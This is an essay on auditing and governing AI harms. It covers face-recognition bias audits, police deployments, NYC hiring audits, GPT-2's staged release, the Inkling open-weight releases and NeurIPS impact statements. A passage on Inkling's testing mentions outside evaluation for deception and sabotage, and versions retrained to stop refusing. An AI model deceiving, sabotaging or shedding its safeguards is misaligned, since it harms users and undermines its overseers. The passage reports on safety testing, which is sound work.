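Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which the companies had not seen (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three services had improved most for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 points to 16.7. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies had not narrowed the gaps by making the services less accurate.

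IBM's own test found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the repeat audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the faces its software classified with more than 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard ones. A company that reviews its own product can choose what to count as an error, often without meaning to mislead anyone.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a small American company, misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Their overall error rates, 8.7% and 6.6%, again looked low. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that being publicly named made those three improve. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as evidence that disclosure can have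 this effect.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so it may have been improving too. The companies named in the first audit could also have tuned their software to similar portraits, since the paper explained how to assemble them. Still, IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit probably prompted those updates.

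IBM tried to fix the problem by assembling a more varied collection of faces, but this caused another harm. The photos came from the sharing site Flickr, and their owners had never agreed to let anyone use them for face recognition. A review that compares only error rates would miss this harm and count the new data as an improvement.

Better gender classification also did not guarantee better face recognition, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mostly makes software miss true matches, while false matches vary between groups even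 in good photos, for instance because the training data included too few people from one group. A company therefore has to measure each kind of error separately for each task.

### What the companies withdrew and what they kept

The companies went much further in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

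The audits had some influence on the companies' decisions about selling to the police, because civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders had cited *Gender Shades* in letters demanding that companies stop those sales. But Microsoft had nearly closed its accuracy gap in gender classification two years earlier, so that gap can hardly explain its decision. By 2020 the dispute was largely about what the police would do with the technology. Amazon had previously argued that people would be much worse off if society outlawed new technology because some might abuse it, a position close to the proactionary principle.

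The three companies treated beneficial uses differently. Amazon let organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims continue to use Rekognition. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering customers the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotional state, and would require them to apply to use its face recognition. It kept the guessing features in Seeing AI, its app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. This preserved a known benefit while preventing shops, for example, from using the same features to profile their customers. It also prevented outside developers from using them to build other aids for blind people. IBM withdrew its service completely, which ended its beneficial uses as well as its harmful ones.

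These decisions also did not keep face recognition away from the police, since other companies were willing to sell it. British forces use software from Cognitec and Corsight, among others. A company may still have a good reason to refuse to sell, such as not wanting to take part, but it should not assume that its refusal prevents all the harm.

### A fair tool and an acceptable use

A bias review can show that a face analysis system works equally well for everyone, but not that anyone should use it. Recognising a group more accurately helps its members when they unlock their phones with their faces, but it also means the police catch more of them when searching a crowd.

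Essex Police, in the east of England, found a racial difference in the performance of its live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing or at risk. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras recognised about half of the actors on the watchlist, and recognised Black actors significantly more often than others. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that a Black offender was therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black actors made up only a quarter of the sample.

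The supplier could remove the first difference by making the cameras equally good at recognising everyone else. Fewer offenders would then escape, which matters to their victims. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) credits the cameras with more than 120 arrests since August 2024, including for robbery and serious sexual offences. But anyone who objects to the police scanning whole crowds would still object, and the surveillance would be more effective. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, 2025).

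American immigration enforcement gives this objection some force. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how federal agents in Minnesota used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan the faces of people they met and search for them in several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed argue that such tools turn immigration enforcement into broader surveillance of immigrants and citizens. A more accurate app would produce fewer false matches, but it would also make that surveillance easier.

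The police can also use an unbiased tool unfairly. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that police decisions about where to deploy live face recognition can burden some communities more than others, even if the software has no bias. Decisions about whom to put on the watchlist can have the same effect, and Essex Police does not routinely collect data on the ethnicity, age or sex of the people on its list. The force has reviewed its past alerts and arrests and reports no sign of disparity, which is useful evidence that a test of the software alone could not have provided.

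People who oppose police use of face recognition still have reason to want it tested, because they may lose the argument and have to live with the system the police choose. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, says live face recognition has no place in a democracy, but also insists that police who use it must not discriminate. It criticised Essex Police for failing to check the software's accuracy before scanning 2.5 million people. The force did have some evidence when it bought the system. Its equality assessment lists two sets of American test results from 2022, both of which the supplier provided (Essex Police, 2026).

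Errors can also seriously harm the person misidentified. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman spent six months in jail after a false match. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. Better measurement might have shown the police how much they needed other evidence, though it would not have forced them to look for it.

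### What the police did with the measurements

British police also use face recognition after a crime to compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and can leave out candidates who score below a chosen threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of this software on 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photos.

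With the threshold at 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. The rate for all Black subjects was 5.5%, so splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of the problem, as in *Gender Shades*. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, but the difference between their rate and that of Black men was statistically significant. The people at risk are those whose custody photos resemble the person the police are looking for.

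At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates, but it found the right person in 91.9% of searches instead of 99.9%. The misses were also unequal, since it found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. No setting in these results was best for everyone, so the police had to weigh false leads against missed offenders.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the order the next month because forces complained that the share of searches producing possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop includes both good and bad leads, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's tests, the higher threshold lost only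 about 8% of the correct matches, though the loss could well be greater with blurred images from real cases. To weigh the two settings, the police needed to know how many right and wrong leads each one produced.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, replies in its *Summary* (2025) that trained staff check every possible match and that investigators must look for other evidence. It has also bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings without significant differences between groups. Human checks reduce the risk of wrongful arrest but don't remove it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but in early 2026 journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to another person of South Asian heritage.

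Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the police. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces concluded, in a statement from their association, the APCC, that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had faced published results and rivals who might do better, whereas the police could set aside an unwelcome result for a year because hardly anyone outside knew of it.

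Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras after receiving the Cambridge results and waited for a second study by the National Physical Laboratory. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that this study found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 on the software's own scale. The force chose 55 and resumed using the cameras in April 2026.

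Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's claim that the cameras then scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false matches. The laboratory had measured a false-match rate of 0.017% with a watchlist of 18,000 people, which would mean about 60 false matches among that many faces. A shorter watchlist could explain the difference, but someone other than the supplier should confirm the supplier's figure.

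A favourable result also applies only to the version tested. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that the most accurate recognition system it compared was not the fairest, and recommends checking every new version separately for each group. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persist in the latest American tests even as the leading products change.

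### Compulsory bias audits

*Gender Shades* depended on two researchers choosing to do the work, but New York City has tried to make bias audits routine in another field, hiring. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. The audits compare outcomes only by race and gender, so a tool could pass while unfairly rejecting older or disabled applicants.

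Few employers have published a bias audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one.

Some audits may be lawfully missing, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors needs no audit, even if the score influences every decision. Outsiders can rarely check how much weight a manager gave the score.

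The city has also done little to find employers that break the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same 32.

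## Staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Inkling in 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI, an AI lab in San Francisco, had to judge what harms its language model GPT-2 might cause if released. The model could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of coherent English. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, and held back the larger versions, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion.

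### Four sizes in nine months

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive social media posts. It hoped that people would use the model to help them write prose, poetry and code, and to study biases in collections of text.

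OpenAI published the larger versions one at a time. The table includes the scores readers later gave to news stories generated by three of these versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI first decided to withhold the full model, and began to describe its approach as a "staged release" only in May. The delays between versions gave OpenAI time to study each one before publishing the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences, and the public time to learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

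OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups to study the larger versions before the public could use them. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on ways to detect the model's output. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so OpenAI could not easily have added dozens more.

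OpenAI could delay the next version of GPT-2, but it could not recall the versions it had already released or stop people from finding better ways to use them. During 2019, other researchers invented nucleus sampling, a new way for a language model to pick each next word. Anyone could apply it to the released versions, and Solaiman and colleagues found the resulting text the hardest to detect. Developers can test a model only with the techniques available at the time, but once they publish the weights, people can also use them with techniques invented later.

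### What OpenAI measured

The credibility scores come from surveys by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. When OpenAI announced the final release in November, one reason it gave was that the new version scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, 6.91 compared with 6.72. But the 774-million version was public only because OpenAI had released it three months earlier. The final version scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, more than four times the increase OpenAI cited.

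The Cornell researchers generated the stories for these scores automatically, as a spammer might. In an earlier test, a person picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models. Readers who noticed errors in the stories often explained them away. The scores do not measure whether the stories changed readers' opinions or votes.

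OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy in a test where the model wrote half the samples. On a real website, the model's share of the text would be much lower. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of 100,000 posts, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the model's posts and 95% of people's. It would flag 950 posts by the model and 4,950 by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be people's. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining the detector with human judgement and data on how accounts behave.

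The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models reproduced the vocabulary and themes of each ideology. An existing detector missed most of their output but rarely flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could make propaganda this way, but not whether they would do so or gain followers by it.

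OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or working plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also acknowledged that state-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse, and the hardest to observe.

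OpenAI also kept a list of benefits. Programmers were using GPT-2 to complete code, Grammarly was using it to correct grammar, and others had built games, chatbots and an experimental system for answering medical questions. OpenAI did not estimate the value of these uses. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they struggled to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and call for better frameworks for this.

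### Why a quiet year settles little

People still disagree about what the lack of visible misuse meant. The fear may have been mistaken, because a model like GPT-2 was never going to be much use to propagandists. OpenAI may also have been right to worry about language models, but too early in worrying about GPT-2. Or the delay may have worked by giving others time to prepare.

A quiet 2019 was likely under all three explanations. Suppose someone initially thinks them equally likely, and gives a quiet year a 95% chance if the fear was mistaken and a 90% chance under either of the others. A quiet year then raises the probability that the fear was mistaken from 33% to only about 35%. The year may also have been less quiet than it looked, since OpenAI could not see what governments and organised criminals did in private.

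The period after November 2019 is more informative, because anyone could then download the full model. If the delay alone had been preventing misuse, misuse should have followed the full release. If defences built during the delay prevented it, there should be evidence of this, such as accounts that a social network removed using a GPT-2 detector. Researchers could also compare GPT-2 with a similar model that was released all at once. If that model was not misused either, the case for the delay would be weaker.

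Criminals and propagandists later used language models much as OpenAI had feared. By 2023 criminals were advertising WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing accounts behind five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models to write comments and articles. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

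This evidence fits the view that the fear of misuse was early. It also suggests that OpenAI overestimated how much cheap text would help propagandists, who still have to get people to read it. It offers little support for the claim that the delay prevented harm, because the misuse involved other, mostly stronger models.

The delay may have mattered more as practice. Larger language models from other developers were already public when OpenAI released the last version in November. OpenAI kept to the schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a community hoping to build far more powerful AI would need many such examples. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because others could easily copy the work, but she thought it might set a useful precedent.

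Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding GPT-2 hindered research on countermeasures more than it hindered copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, as detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones. The four partners had access to the larger models, but other researchers who wanted to build a detector had to wait for their release. From May, though, they could work with samples that OpenAI published from all four versions.

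### When any one developer can release

Before OpenAI released the full model, Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan trained their own copy of GPT-2 and published it in August 2019, partly to prove that they could. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results from what OpenAI had already described.

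When several developers can each release something on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 41%. With ten developers, it rises to about 65%.

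The developers could avoid most of this by agreeing to release only if a majority thinks it safe. At least three of the five would then have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. This depends on their errors being independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, so voting will help little.

A rule that lets any one developer block a release creates the opposite risk, that a safe and useful model is withheld. If each of the five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a model dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, which will sometimes favour release.

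In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his own copy of GPT-2 on 1 July. He explained his reasons at length and asked people to persuade him otherwise. After talking to staff at OpenAI and to other researchers, he decided not to release it. He had not changed most of his views about GPT-2, but he now thought researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. His decision was largely symbolic, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had published.

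Gokaslan and Cohen's release shows how one team can undermine every other team's decision to withhold a model. The unilateralist's curse applies only when release is a mistake, however, and nobody has shown that theirs was. Developers also struggled to pool their judgements because they knew so little about each other's work. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was mostly unable to find out how far other replication efforts had progressed.

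A leak can also defeat a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The risk grows with the number of people who have early access. If 50 partners each have a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

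A developer also chooses its own early testers, and may choose people who are unlikely to find or report problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and a wider mix of testers would discover more uses. The board could not restrain a developer that refused to take part.

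### Inkling and the most open option

Mira Murati was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes. In July 2026 she faced a similar decision as head of her own company, Thinking Machines, which published the weights of Inkling on the 15th. The model has 975 billion parameters and works with text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes it as a good base for customisation and acknowledges that stronger open and closed models exist. The developer and blogger Simon Willison liked much about the release and thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models.

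Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling-Small on 30 July, after those of the larger Inkling, reversing the order OpenAI had used. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the smaller model performs comparably to Inkling at about a quarter of the size. In 2019 OpenAI could use size as a rough guide to danger, since its larger models wrote better. Size is a much less reliable guide when a model can match another four times as large.

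Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published the day after Inkling-Small, asks of any release whether the model is safe, including after someone has removed its safeguards. It also asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready, by which the company means society's defences against misuse.

Thinking Machines tested both Inkling models for knowledge of weapons and hacking, for compliance with harmful requests, and for their responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also examined Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to bring out the most harmful behaviour they were capable of. The model's documentation, *Inkling-NVFP4*, adds that some tests used versions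 altered to stop refusing requests.

The worst-case test matters because a user with the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. OpenAI had used the same approach before publishing its gpt-oss model in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Outside approval of a test can easily be mistaken for approval of a release, which also depends on the benefits and on how much risk is acceptable.

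Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives some protection against such retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this protection lasted through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. A user can still give a filtered model the missing material in a prompt. Thinking Machines is interested in filtering but calls it an open research question.

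Readiness is harder to test than a model. The company describes it as layers of defence: organisations patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers build better defensive tools. Defenders need capable models to prepare, but wider access also helps attackers. The company therefore proposes intermediate stages, such as monitored access through its own servers or access for vetted defenders. For Inkling, the company relied mainly on comparing the model with open models already available to download.

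The company derives a rule from these two questions. At each step, it should "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and use what it learns from each release to decide the next. The rule puts some burden of proof on the developer, who needs evidence to justify openness. It does not specify how strong that evidence must be. The company decides that itself, and it also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models such as Inkling.

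Thinking Machines applied the rule to its next model, Inkling 2 Small. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced that the model was available through Tinker with closed weights, and that the weights would be released the following week, once external safety testing was complete. Unsloth's *Inkling*, a guide to running the models, gives 12 November as the release date.

Outside testers can finish a planned set of tests in a week, but that is very little time for the company to learn what customers do with a model, or for hospitals and power companies to fix their software. The company has a reason to hurry, because defenders learn little from a model that newer ones have overtaken. But delaying an irreversible step is valuable because of what the developer learns in the meantime, and a developer learns much less from a week of hosted use than from the months OpenAI took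 between versions of GPT-2. Announcing a date in advance also makes it more awkward to act on a bad result.

### Small steps and a growing total

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI compared the largest GPT-2 with the version before it, and Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them.

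Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a developer considering the direct effect of its own decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of its benefits. A developer that counted all the harm people could do with its model, including harm they could do without it, would withhold too much.

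But many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a type of attack succeeds 10% of the time, and each new open model raises that by 3 percentage points. After ten releases the attack succeeds 40% of the time, yet every developer can truthfully report that its own model added only 3 points. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, which makes the next one look acceptable. Defences may improve too, so the total may not grow this way, but nobody could tell by looking only at the latest release.

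How much a new model adds depends on what it is compared with, as Inkling 2 Small shows. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on an index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, whose weights had come out just over three months earlier. On one test of multi-step office-style automation, it scored 46%, up from Inkling-Small's 5%. Chinese open-weight models still scored higher on the index. The new model could therefore add little to what was already available while being far more capable than anything the company had published in the summer. The index doesn't measure danger, but the same could be true of a dangerous ability.

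To show whether small increases in risk are adding up, a developer could compare a new model with both the best model available now and the best one available on a fixed earlier date, and report both results. The developer should also say whether the baseline includes closed models. Closed models are often stronger, so including them makes a new open model look less risky, but the owners of closed models can watch for misuse and block accounts.

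Even with a well-chosen baseline, marginal risk is difficult to measure. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research and lists marginal risk among the unsolved problems. One question it raises is how quickly safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time, data or computing power. A company that knew the answer could state how much attacker effort its conclusion about marginal risk accounts for.

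### Benefits that nobody planned

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it listed writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition as some uses it expected for such models, but not programming. By July a former OpenAI intern had trained GPT-2 on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub to build Deep TabNine, which completed programmers' code as they typed. OpenAI added programming to its list of benefits after someone else had shown that it worked. Writing code later became one of the most important uses of language models.

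The smaller models could also be used for harm. Researchers fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish first, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Releasing a model openly lets more people experiment with it, including some with bad intentions.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached much the same view in 2024. Its *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* explains that new effects come from how people use a model as well as from the model itself, so technical tests "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used". Making weights widely available generally increases both benefits and risks. For example, a foreign government could use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people, to disrupt an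 election, but the danger grows when schoolchildren everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates.

NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast to say whether open weights added more risk than benefit overall. It also noted that people may disagree about whether a given effect is a harm or a benefit. It drew on research recommending plans that set dates for reconsidering a decision as evidence comes in. Such plans are more useful to a government, which can change a rule, than to a developer that has already published its weights and can reconsider only its next release.

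Defenders of openness have arguments besides unexpected uses. Thinking Machines argues that the people doing a job know best what AI should do for them, and that open weights let outsiders inspect and change the assumptions a developer has built into a model. It also worries that without openness, a few labs would hold most of the expertise.

Some of these benefits don't require open weights. Customers could fine-tune Inkling 2 Small on Tinker in the week before its weights were published, when the company could still have withdrawn the model. A fair comparison therefore weighs the marginal risk of publishing the weights against the marginal benefit, which is what people can do with their own copy but not through the company's service. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, study the model's inner workings, and keep using it if the company raises its prices or closes. They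 can also try something the company would have forbidden, whether an attack or a good idea that nobody there had considered.

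## Ethics reviews that ask researchers to predict the effects of their work

OpenAI chose to write about the possible harms of GPT-2. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a paper to write about the possible effects of their own research. Their statements are an unusual record of what people who build AI expected it to do.

### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

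In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors for a statement of their paper's "potential broader impact," covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) describe in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* how little official guidance authors received. NeurIPS linked to a few unofficial guides and told authors they could simply write that theoretical work had no foreseeable consequences for society. It promised on one page not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers could flag papers that worried them for a separate group of ethics reviewers to examine.

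The compulsory statement lasted one year. As Ashurst, Hine and colleagues explain in *AI Ethics Statements*, the organisers concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. In 2021 they replaced the statement with a checklist, where authors indicated whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any discussion now counted toward the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. In 2024 NeurIPS added positive effects to the question.

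Far fewer authors wrote about the effects of their work once they had a choice. About 90% of the 2020 papers included at least an attempt at a statement. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in only 768 of the 2021 papers, or 33%. Their software searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed discussions that used other words. They checked a dozen of the remaining papers by hand and found no such discussions. Even if the software missed a discussion in one in five of the remaining papers, the share would still be under half.

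The 2026 rules keep the checklist. Under the NeurIPS (2026) author template, a paper without one faces rejection before review. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors should consider negative effects on society but don't have to include a section about them. The handbook's code of ethics lists eight areas of concern, including surveillance, deception and environmental damage, but has no matching list of benefits. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and calls for safeguards on any released model with a high risk of misuse.

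Ethics reviewers still see mainly the papers that technical reviewers flag. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and recommend changes, but only the programme's organisers can reject a paper. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and reserves them for gross violations. Each volunteer reads up to five papers, and the main review period lasts two weeks. By then the authors have finished the research, so a reviewer can more easily improve their discussion of a harm than change the work itself.

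### What the researchers foresaw

Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference and found a median length of 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical effects, which few teams could afford. About 10% of papers opted out, and the rate was 25% among theory papers. Statements averaged 166 words for papers on computer vision, the field behind face recognition, and 265 words for papers on health.

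Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors discussed harms as well as benefits. They found at least one positive word in 90% of statements and at least one negative word in 80%, so at least 70% contained both. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. The researchers call this a crude proxy. For example, an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means a benefit, but the count would miss it if the author used no positive word.

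Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found the same emphasis on benefits. Some authors mentioned no harms, and others added a brief caveat at the end. One team described the good its method could do, then noted that the military might use it, as it might use any method of that type. The table shows the share of the 300 statements that raised each subject, whether as a benefit or a harm.

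| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and jobs | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

Engineers already value efficiency, the most common subject, and many authors did not explain how it would benefit anyone. A faster method might save energy or make surveillance cheaper. Bias and privacy were well-known problems by 2020, so naming them took little foresight.

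Most statements were also vague about who might be affected, when, and what to do about it. In 193 of the 300 (64%), authors mentioned who might be affected, though they often named only a field such as healthcare. Only 31 included a time frame, usually just "immediate" or "long-term". In 72 (24%), authors indicated who should act to prevent harm, naming companies, engineers, policymakers, other researchers and sometimes themselves.

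Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 statements, which authors had chosen to write. In 33, authors warned about malicious users, repeatedly naming a few dangers such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. In 41, they warned of harm from using a method outside the conditions it was designed for. Although NeurIPS now asked only about harms, authors also discussed benefits in 84 statements. In two, they asserted that the benefits would outweigh the harms. Liu and colleagues want authors who make this claim to support it with evidence.

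Few of the 2021 authors did anything about the harms they named. In 26 statements they proposed a remedy, and in five they had already applied one. One team worried about the energy needed to train its models and provided an approximate method that needed much less computing. Another feared that its algorithm could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, but wrote only that people should prevent this.

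Authors often left the problem to the engineers who would apply their method, to future research or to their whole subfield. Some argued that their paper added no harm beyond what similar papers had already made possible. Developers make the same marginal-risk argument about open weights, and in both cases small increases in risk can add up.

These three studies show how researchers wrote about the future effects of their work, but none checked which of the predicted effects later occurred.

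### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 21 reviews, the reviewer raised a policy issue, such as missing evidence that a committee had approved experiments on people or animals. In 67, the reviewer raised broader concerns, such as discrimination, surveillance or the use of a dubious dataset.

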